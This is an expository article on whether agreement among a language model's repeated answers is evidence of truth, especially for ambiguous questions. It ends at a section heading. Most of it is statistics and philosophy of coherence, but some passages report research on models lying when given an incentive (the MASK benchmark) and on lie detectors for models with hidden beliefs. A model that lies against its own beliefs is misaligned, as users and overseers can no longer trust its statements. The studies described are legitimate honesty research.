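# Self-consistency as a sign of truthfulness when language model assistants answer ambiguous questions

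## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. Assistants are often right, but *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) observed that they also state falsehoods confidently, so a confident tone is little evidence that an answer is true. Someone who cannot check an answer can still compare it with the assistant's other replies. Agreement among those replies is called self-consistency, and it is natural to take it as a sign of truth.

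Suppose a woman who knows nothing about video games wants to talk to her nephew about his favourite series. She asks an assistant, "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" and it answers "Appalachia". She can't tell whether that is right, so she asks again in a new conversation and gets the same answer. She asks whether the assistant knows where the game takes place, and it says it does. She then asks for an explanation, and it gives a short one that is consistent with its earlier answers, saying that in *Fallout 76* the player leaves an underground shelter in 2102 to resettle Appalachia.

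The question of where the new Fallout game takes place comes from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries, many of which have more than one meaning. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example, in which the answer is Appalachia once the question names *Fallout 76*. But that game came out in 2018, and the nephew may be thinking of *Fallout 4* (2015), the latest numbered game, which takes place around Boston. He may also mean a game that isn't out yet. *Bethesda confirms Fallout 5, Fallout 3 and New Vegas remasters* (Sims, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publisher, Bethesda, confirmed *Fallout 5*, remasters of two older games and a new Fallout game from the studio Obsidian, all without release dates. If he means the *Fallout 3* remaster, the answer would be the Washington, D.C., area. If he means Obsidian's game, there is no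 public answer yet. According to Centrum.cz's *Bethesda chystá hned čtyři projekty ze světa Falloutu*, it is still unclear whether that game will follow on from the studio's earlier *Fallout: New Vegas* or go to a different part of the series' world. Each of these possibilities is a *reading*, one of the meanings an ambiguous question can have.

### Why two conversations can differ

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The program splits the phrase into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which update each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next, such as "Angels". The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats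 the procedure.

The software usually picks the next token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose that after the Fallout question a model gives "Appalachia" a probability of 0.7, "Boston" 0.2 and "Washington" 0.1. If ten people ask in ten fresh conversations, about seven will get Appalachia and the rest will get something else. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Even temperature 0 may not make two runs identical. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, note that some models may route the same request through different parts of the network, which an outside user cannot see.

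Chance only partly explains why a model's answers vary. The probabilities of different answers depend on all the text in the model's context, so an earlier chat about *Fallout 4* or a slightly different wording can shift them. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that what the user leaves out also matters. On their account, no prompt, however clever, can bypass the context and reveal what the model "really thinks".

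### Kinds of consistency

The woman in the example ran several tests, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| What the user does | With the Fallout question | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the identical question | Asks it again in a fresh conversation | Sample agreement |
| Rewords the question | "What is the setting of the latest Fallout?" | Cross-context consistency |
| Changes the surrounding text | Asks it after a chat about *Fallout 4* | Cross-context consistency |
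| Checks a claim to know against an answer | "Do you know where it takes place?", then the question itself | Cross-context consistency |
| Checks the answer against an explanation | Asks for the reasons and sees whether they lead to Appalachia | Answer–explanation consistency |

*Sample agreement* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Much of the literature uses the word self-consistency only for this. For example, Cole and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted how many exactly matched the greedy answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

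*Cross-context consistency* is broader. It means that a model's replies to related questions fit together when the questions come in separate conversations or with different text around them. *Answer–explanation consistency* means that the explanation a model gives would produce the answer it gave. A test can combine the two. Bartsch and colleagues used number sequences that have more than one correct continuation. They asked for the next number in one conversation and the rule behind the sequence in another, then checked whether the rule produced the number.

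An explanation can pass such a check without being a *faithful explanation*, which is one that reports what led the model to its answer. The account of *Fallout 76* supports the answer "Appalachia" even if the model gave that answer for a different reason.

### Three sources of doubt

A model's repeated answers to a question may differ because of the model or because of the question. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of doubt because each needs a different reply.

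A *knowledge gap* arises when the question is clear and has a single right answer, but the model hasn't learned it. The assistant should then look the answer up or abstain, which means saying "I don't know".

A *multi-answer question* is just as clear but has several correct answers. One example is a request for an animal that lives in the desert. Even a model that is very accurate about deserts may answer "camel" in one conversation and "fennec fox" in the next, because the probability is spread over all the good candidates. Both answers are correct, even though they differ. A reply can name one animal, or several if the user wants a list.

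An *underspecified question*, such as the Fallout question, leaves out something needed to determine its meaning. The assistant should ask what the user meant.

To hold everything else steady, Goloburda and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 539 questions, starting from questions with several right answers. For the first version, they narrowed the question until only one answer was right. For the second, they asked for any one of the right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). For the third, they removed details from the narrowed version until nobody could answer it without asking for clarification.

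Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, preferred to give the user every plausible answer at once, each with a reworded version of the question that it answers, rather than ask which meaning she intended. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead supplies a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. Asking a clarifying question works when the user knows what she meant. The woman in the example might not be able to say which Fallout game her nephew has in mind, so a short list of games and places would probably serve her better.

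In practice the sources of doubt mix. Cole and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the facts, and write the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q),$$

where $d$ runs over the readings. Say a model puts a probability of 0.6 on the *Fallout 76* reading and, given that reading, 0.95 on "Appalachia". If no other reading leads to the same answer, "Appalachia" turns up in 57 percent of samples. Now swap the numbers, so that the model is nearly certain of the reading and shaky on the fact. The result is 57 percent again. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell these cases apart, although a clarifying question would help in one and a reference book in the other.

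A question can have several valid answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, since Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under one reading. By this rule, the answers "Appalachia" and "Boston" are a sign that the Fallout question is ambiguous, but "Appalachia" and "West Virginia" are not.

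### Truth and honesty

"Appalachia" is a true answer in the sense that at least one sensible reading of the question makes it true, but the woman needs an answer that is true on the reading she meant. An honest answer is one that matches what the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. A person who thinks that *Fallout 76* takes place in Boston, and says so, gives an honest answer that is false.

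In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a set of test questions to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the replies agreed, they treated the shared answer as the model's belief; if not, they recorded that it had none. They then gave the model a reason to say something false and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted the belief. Agreement in this procedure identifies the model's belief but doesn't show that the belief is true, so the researchers checked it against the facts separately. Across 27 models from 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

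Researchers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. Levinstein and Herrmann tested methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity. One method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to use that activity to separate true statements from false ones. On LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023, the probes classified scientific statements correctly 81 to 83 percent of the time. On simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is below chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that models lack beliefs. They rejected the best-known arguments that models cannot have any, and called the question largely empirical. Their follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposed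 conditions that something inside a model would have to meet to count as belief-like.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a more pragmatic approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. According to the paper, such beliefs are much less stable in models than in people or animals, because a change of context easily alters them.

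Newer evidence suggests that this instability shrinks as models improve. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases, covering kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of the replies to estimate the model's degree of belief about each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the other replies. The predictions ordered replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. So the best models behave as if their replies reflected a fairly stable degree of belief, at least on well-defined yes-or-no questions.

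It is still hard to detect when a model contradicts its beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and on 13 models with hidden beliefs from training. The detectors that rely on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on the second group, and Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

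Even a settled answer to the dispute would leave the woman's problem in place, because a steady false belief would produce steady false answers.

### AUROC and calibration

To test whether a model's more consistent answers are more likely to be true, researchers ask it many questions with known answers. They give each of its answers a confidence score, such as the share of samples that agree, and compare the scores with whether the answers were correct.

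Imagine five answers. Three are right and have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Two are wrong, with 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and in five of them the right answer has the higher score; the exception is 0.5 against 0.7. The *AUROC* is that fraction, 5/6 or about 0.83. It is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Smolin and Wilder use a generalisation of it that also covers replies with more than two possible values.)

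We can now add a sixth answer, a wrong one that the model repeats in every sample. This is a *self-consistent error*. It scores 1.0 and outranks all three right answers, so the AUROC drops to 5/9, or 0.56.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a hundred answers each have a score of 0.8, good calibration means that about eighty of them are correct. Cole and colleagues check this by sorting answers into ten equal groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the hundred answers would then each have a score of 0.4 even though about eighty would still be correct.

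When a question is ambiguous, both measures also depend on how the answers are graded. A grader who accepts any sensible reading will mark "Appalachia" as correct, but one who knows that the nephew meant *Fallout 4* will not. The same agreement score then counts as a success in a study that uses the first grader and as a failure in a study that uses the second.

### How common ambiguous questions are

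Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a standard benchmark of real Google searches that earlier researchers had treated as having one answer each. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and wrote a more precise question for each. They found more than one answer for 51 percent of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions. The figure was lower for the training questions, at 47 percent, probably because only one annotator worked on each and missed some readings.

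Most of these questions look ordinary. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the cinema release. In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39 percent), while in 13 percent the answer depended on when the question was asked, as it does for the Fallout question. Often the ambiguity became clear only after someone had read about the subject, and a person asking an assistant has not done that reading.

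"Over half" may be too high, however. Lee and colleagues re-examined 1,679 of the questions under their stricter definition and moved 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. One of the 206 was about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, for which the annotators had listed a peak, a state and a country as separate answers. Judging by the totals, about 600 of the questions were originally labelled ambiguous, so roughly a third of them lost that label. A cut of that size would lower Min and colleagues' figure from half to about a third. This estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues balanced their sample across question types and had already dropped 321 questions whose answers change over time, a group the Fallout question would belong to.

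Even at a rate of one third, a user will regularly ask a question that has several readings without noticing, but she can see whether the assistant's replies agree. How much should that agreement raise her confidence that the answer is true and is about the game she meant?

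## What probability theory says about agreement and truth

How strongly self-agreement indicates truth depends on how often the assistant agrees with itself when it is wrong. An imaginary model, when asked again, might repeat its first answer on 90 percent of the questions it gets right and 30 percent of those it gets wrong. If it gets 70 out of 100 questions right, it repeats 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 63 of the 72 repeated answers, or 87.5 percent, are right.

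On harder questions, the same model might get only 20 out of 100 right. If it repeats right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it repeats 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. A repeated answer is then right only 43 percent of the time, although it looks the same to the user as a repeated answer to an easier question.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, covers any such rates:

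$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

The rule is easier to use with odds. Agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. If a model repeated its wrong answers as often as its right ones, the ratio would be 1 and agreement wouldn't change the odds, even if the model agreed with itself every time.

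Disagreement is evidence that an answer is wrong. In the example, the model fails to repeat 10 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones, so disagreement divides the odds that an answer is right by 7.

| Chance the first answer is right | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 20% | 43% | 3% |

With these rates, a user learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. The reverse would be true if a model repeated half of its right answers and 5 percent of its wrong ones. Agreement would then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 10, while disagreement would roughly halve them.

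Both rows of the table have the same AUROC, 0.80 (counting ties as half), because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. So to judge how far to trust a repeated answer, a user needs to know both the AUROC and how often the model is right on questions like hers.

### Witnesses who share a source

People tend to trust witnesses who agree, and often they should. The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A witness could tell many different false stories, so if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the most likely explanation is that it is true.

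How strongly agreement indicates truth depends heavily on the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 40 percent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers. They agree on the truth in 16 percent of cases and on the same error in 1.8 percent, so when they agree, they are right about 90 percent of the time. If there is only one wrong answer, as with a yes-or-no question, they agree on the error in 36 percent of cases, so when they agree, they are right about 31 percent of the time.

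Votes between two options have their own theory, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, look at the theorem from the position of a user who sees only the votes. When $K$ independent advisers, each right with probability $p$, all give the same answer, the chance that they are right is

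$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, three advisers who agree are right 93 percent of the time, and ten are right 99.98 percent of the time. When advisers disagree, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin. An eight-to-six majority has an 84.5 percent chance of being right, the same as a two-to-zero majority. Some dissent is normal even in an excellent panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 percent of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong.

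The woman with the Fallout question can't rely on agreement among ten fresh conversations as she could on agreement among ten such advisers. The conversations are independent in the sense that none influences another, but they all use the same model, trained on the same text, and start from the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same errors if they rely on the same evidence. Similarly, ten people who have read the same inaccurate article will independently repeat what it says.

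Suppose that on some question a model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. A single sample is right 40 percent of the time, but the majority of 11 samples is right only 25 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 samples only about 2 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the most probable answer is right. If the woman asked a thousand times, she would get a very precise estimate of the probability that the model gives to "Appalachia", but all the answers would still come from one source.

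Perfect agreement can be a sign that the samples share their errors. Ten independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time would all be right in fewer than 3 percent of cases. So if a model that is right on 70 percent of questions gives ten identical answers to most of them, its samples do not behave like those advisers. The reason may be harmless, since a model may almost always get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. For groups of different advisers, Sasahara and colleagues therefore suggest first allowing for differences in difficulty and ability, then treating only any remaining lack of dissent as evidence of shared error.

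Asking other models helps, but less than their number suggests. If $n$ voters have an average correlation of $\gamma$ with one another, their vote share is about as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten language models that were acting as judges of other models' work. The average correlation was 0.21, so by this formula the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges the dependence was stronger, even when they came from different companies.

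The formula describes how stable the vote is, and a stable vote can be wrong. If shared influences never make the typical voter worse than a coin toss, the majority still converges on the truth as the group grows, but more slowly. But if some questions mislead most voters at once, some error remains however large the group becomes. In the model of correlated voters in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), this remaining error falls to zero as the correlation falls to zero. With perfect correlation, the group is no more accurate than one member.

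Shared error may even grow as models improve in other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. Two wrong answers were more likely to coincide with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. In the example with 70 right answers, if the model repeated 60 percent of its wrong answers instead of 30 percent, the chance that a repeated answer was right would fall from 87.5 to 78 percent.

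### When coherence supports truth

Replies can support each other without being identical. The woman also has an explanation that fits the answer, and she may feel that the whole story fits together. Philosophers call this coherence and have argued for decades about whether it makes a set of beliefs more likely to be true.

Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, we should believe them even if each report would be worthless by itself. Lewis had held that each report needs at least a little credibility to begin with. In 2002 Erik Olsson proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. Olsson's result follows from how reports change the odds. A witness is just as likely to give a worthless report whether the claim is true or false, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number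 of worthless reports leaves the odds unchanged. Two independent reports with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the odds by a factor of 2.25. If the second witness copies the first, the second report has a ratio of 1 and the total stays at 1.5.

A more coherent set of replies is not necessarily more likely to be true than a less coherent one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in 2003, even for independent witnesses who all have some credibility. They found two sets of three claims such that one set is more probable when the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more probable when they are more reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks the two sets the same way at every level of reliability, and that ranking must sometimes be wrong. In 2005 Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who make the same claim. Agreement on an improbable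 claim is more striking, but the claim was also less likely to be true before they made it, and which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable.

These theorems are compatible with the Bayes calculation. Agreement can still raise the probability of an answer, but a user cannot compare two assistants' stories and conclude that the more coherent one is more likely to be true. Some philosophers, such as Michael Huemer, reject the definition of independence that the proofs use. Others accept the proofs but doubt that they matter much in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, on almost all the established measures, greater coherence goes with a higher probability of truth in most cases. The same entry describes a negative use of coherence that the theorems don't rule out, which is that a conflict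 between beliefs is often a good reason to reconsider them.

### The reading the user meant

So far, a "right" answer has meant a correct answer to a question with one meaning. The Fallout question has several. Cole and colleagues sum over the readings of a question, weighting the answers on each reading by how probable that reading is. We can use their sum to see what happens when a model and its users favour different readings. Suppose there are only two readings, *Fallout 76* and *Fallout 4*, and the model knows the facts about both games perfectly. The model takes the question to be about *Fallout 76* in 95 percent of cases, but 40 percent of the people who ask mean *Fallout 4*.

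The probability of "Appalachia" is then $1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05 = 0.95$. Two fresh conversations will both produce it about 90 percent of the time, which looks like high confidence. Yet a single answer fits what the user meant in only 59 percent of cases ($0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$).

The model has no information about which game the user has in mind, so it is just as likely to repeat "Appalachia" to someone who means *Fallout 4* as to someone who means *Fallout 76*. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that "Appalachia" is the answer the user wanted stays at 60 percent however many times the model repeats it. Only evidence about the user's intention, such as an earlier remark about *Fallout 4* or a reply to a clarifying question, can change that.

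Real models also get facts wrong, which adds to the errors caused by ambiguity. Suppose agreement gives an 87.5 percent chance, as in the first example, that an answer is right on the model's reading of the question, and that 60 percent of users share that reading. If the other reading has a different answer, the repeated answer has a $0.875 \times 0.6$, or 52.5 percent, chance of being right for a given user.

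A model could instead vary its reading in the same proportions as its users, with 60 percent of its answers about *Fallout 76* and 40 percent about *Fallout 4*. The disagreement among its answers would then alert users to the ambiguity. But even if the model knew the facts perfectly, a single answer would be right for $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52$ percent of users instead of 59. An assistant that names both games and both places avoids this trade-off.

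### What the spread of answers can show

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) works out in general what we can infer from the spread of a model's answers. It counts answers with the same meaning as one answer and compares $p$, the probabilities that the model gives to the different answers, with $p^*$, the probabilities that an ideal model would give. For "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", $p^*$ puts all the probability on insulin. For "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", it spreads the probability over metformin and several other drugs.

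They measure spread by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when a single answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when $K$ answers are equally probable. *Semantic entropy*, a widely used measure of a model's uncertainty, applies this formula to sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. Logarithms below are natural.

The model's own error is the gap between $p^*$ and $p$, for which they use a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

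$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \log \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}.$$

The gap is 0 if the model matches the ideal exactly. When there is only one right answer, the gap is $-\log p(\text{right answer})$, which shrinks as the model gives that answer a higher probability.

When a question has one right answer, a high spread of answers guarantees a sizeable error, because entropy above a given level limits how probable any single answer can be. If that limit is 40 percent, the right answer has a probability of at most 40 percent, so a sampled answer is wrong at least 60 percent of the time. The error, measured as the negative log of the right answer's probability, is then at least $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$. The most common answer may still be correct. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 40 percent of the time and names six other cities 10 percent of the time each,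 its error is large by this measure, but a vote among its answers would still pick Canberra.

**Low entropy, one right answer.** If entropy is below about 0.2, some answer has a probability of at least about 95 percent. The error is tiny if that answer is right, but at least $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$ if it is wrong, because the right answer then has a probability of at most about 5 percent. Entropy is the same in both cases, so low entropy alone doesn't guarantee that the likely answer is right.

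Tomov and colleagues get a probable guarantee from the model's average error over all questions. If that average is 0.3, and every confidently wrong answer contributes at least 3, then at most 10 percent of all questions can have confidently wrong answers. Suppose the model is confident on 60 percent of questions. At most one in six of its confident answers can then be wrong, so at least 83 percent are right. The general form is

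$$P(\text{small error} \mid \text{low spread}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-\gamma)\;P(\text{low spread})},$$

where $\bar L$ is the average error and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that the top answer can have at that level of spread. With an average error of 1.2 instead of 0.3, the same calculation guarantees only that a third of the confident answers are right. As with Bayes' rule, what agreement is worth depends on how good the model is at the kind of question the user asks.

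Both guarantees fail when a question can have several right answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. If all three are right and these are the ideal proportions, the model has no error. If only C is right, its error is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$. Entropy, sample agreement and any other quantity calculated from the three percentages alone are the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any set of output probabilities there are two such possibilities, one with no error and one with an error of at least $\log K$.

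By their definition, a model can have a large error even if it is always right. When asked for one essential component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), a model that always says "heat" has a large error because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. This definition is arguably strange for this purpose, since a user who wants one true answer won't care about the other two, but the proof doesn't really depend on it. In the example with A, B and C, every answer is true in one case and 80 percent are false in the other, and you still can't tell the two cases apart from the spread.

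Low spread can mislead as well. The model that chose *Fallout 76* 95 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.2, low enough to count as confident. If the ideal proportions match what users mean, split 60 to 40 percent, its error is about 0.56. On a question with one right answer, a model that gave that answer 95 percent of the time would have an error of about 0.05.

Using several models doesn't solve the problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible. Yet if all three answers are equally good, the average of the models matches the ideal exactly.

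The result applies to calculations that use only the output probabilities, but a person can also look at the question. Tomov and colleagues note that the problem comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. Someone who knows that a question has exactly one right answer can use the first two results, and someone who knows that it has many equally good answers can read high spread as a good sign. The methods in Tomov and colleagues' experiments had no such knowledge, and most scores did little better than guessing once questions had several answers. A request to "name one" desert animal makes it obvious that there are several answers, but the Fallout question gives no such hint to someone who doesn't know the games.

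### Consistency inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity might be able to find what the model knows without relying on its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to do this called contrast-consistent search, which looks in that activity for a pattern that is consistent in the way truth is.

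The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run the model on both versions and record its internal activity. From the activity for each "Yes" version, they subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for the "No" versions, to remove the difference caused by the word itself. Then they train a simple probe to turn the activity into a number between 0 and 1, which they hope will be the probability that the version is true.

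Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Its training penalises it for two things:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" version and $x^-$ the "No" version. The first penalty makes the two probabilities add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. A probe could satisfy that by always giving 0.5, so the second penalty pushes one of the probabilities towards 0.

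Across ten sets of questions and five models, including GPT-J and T5, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. Probes trained with the right answers reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not. They argued that truth has a structure that few other features of a model share.

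Both penalties stay the same if a probe swaps true and false on every question. Consistency therefore can't determine which labelling is correct, so Burns and colleagues used the more accurate one in their evaluation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can meet the consistency conditions perfectly by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, even one that has nothing to do with truth, such as containing an even number of letters. If the question has the property, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the reverse. The two numbers always add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so both penalties are 0. They also showed that, with a slightly corrected version of the penalties, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing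 its total penalty.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a probe this simple can detect any given property in the model's activity. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes should have learned whether each review was positive, but their accuracy fell to chance, and many detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes mostly tracked her opinion instead of the review.

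Random words are an artificial distraction, so they also tried a subtler one. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the more accurate ones only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods scored well on the same test, so this result is weaker than the one with added words.

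On ordinary prompts, the probes often found truth, perhaps because it was then the most prominent pattern in the activity. But the experiments show that consistency alone doesn't pick it out. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that adding more consistency conditions won't solve this, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as its own. Their conjecture resembles an old argument against coherence as a test of truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls the alternative systems objection: for every coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. For example, a fan who has mixed up two Fallout games could answer a long series of questions without contradicting himself.

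### Is measured uncertainty only clustering?

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of criticism to the whole field, arguing that the mainstream methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are just unsupervised clustering, or sorting items into groups that aren't specified in advance. Semantic entropy fits this description well, since it groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how they spread over the groups. In a conference talk, Chen and colleagues gave the example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia. Its answers form a single group even though all three are wrong.

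The description fits less well for methods that ask the model whether its own answer is true and score the answer by the probability of the word "True". Chen and colleagues support the description with a plot in which the model's internal activity looks different for high and low scores. But the model computes the score from that activity, so we would expect a difference whatever the score measured.

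They also compared the questions that three methods rated most uncertain, using the model Qwen2.5-32B. When each method picked its top tenth, any two methods shared only 8 to 22 percent of the questions that either had picked. This is a good reason not to rely on a single score, although it is hard to reconcile with their claim that all the methods measure essentially the same thing.

The main reply to them is that a calculation can be evidence of truth without using any information about it. The imaginary model's agreement test was such a calculation, and passing it tripled the odds that an answer was right. So Chen and colleagues go too far when they call current methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality". Their response to a version of this argument is that good average scores hide the most dangerous errors, the ones a model repeats with confidence. They have a point, because 9 of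 the imaginary model's 30 wrong answers pass the test, despite its respectable AUROC of 0.80.

They would rather judge a method by how many errors it catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of right answers. That standard is sensible for a system that checks drug doses, but much stricter than anyone needs for a casual conversation about video games. The agreement test would fail it badly, because it raises false alarms on 10 percent of right answers.

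Another objection is that larger models will solve the problem. Better models give a higher share of right answers, so an answer they repeat is more likely to be right even if the test itself stays the same. But if the errors that remain become more consistent, as Althoubi found with reasoning, some of that gain disappears. Resampling can't show which effect is larger, because finding out how often a model repeats its mistakes requires checking its answers against the facts.

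## An experiment in which every right answer is known

Bartsch and colleagues used number sequences in their 2023 study because a computer can list all the right answers, which makes checking easy. The study began at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams try out safety research. The team's slides, *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, start from two requests people make of assistants, "Do you know X?" and "Explain answer Y". A truthful reply to either has to fit what the assistant would say in another conversation.

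According to the slides, the team wanted questions with several right answers so that it could measure consistency separately from accuracy. A model can answer such a question correctly twice and still contradict itself, which is impossible when there is only one right answer.

### Two ways to continue 7, 11, 15

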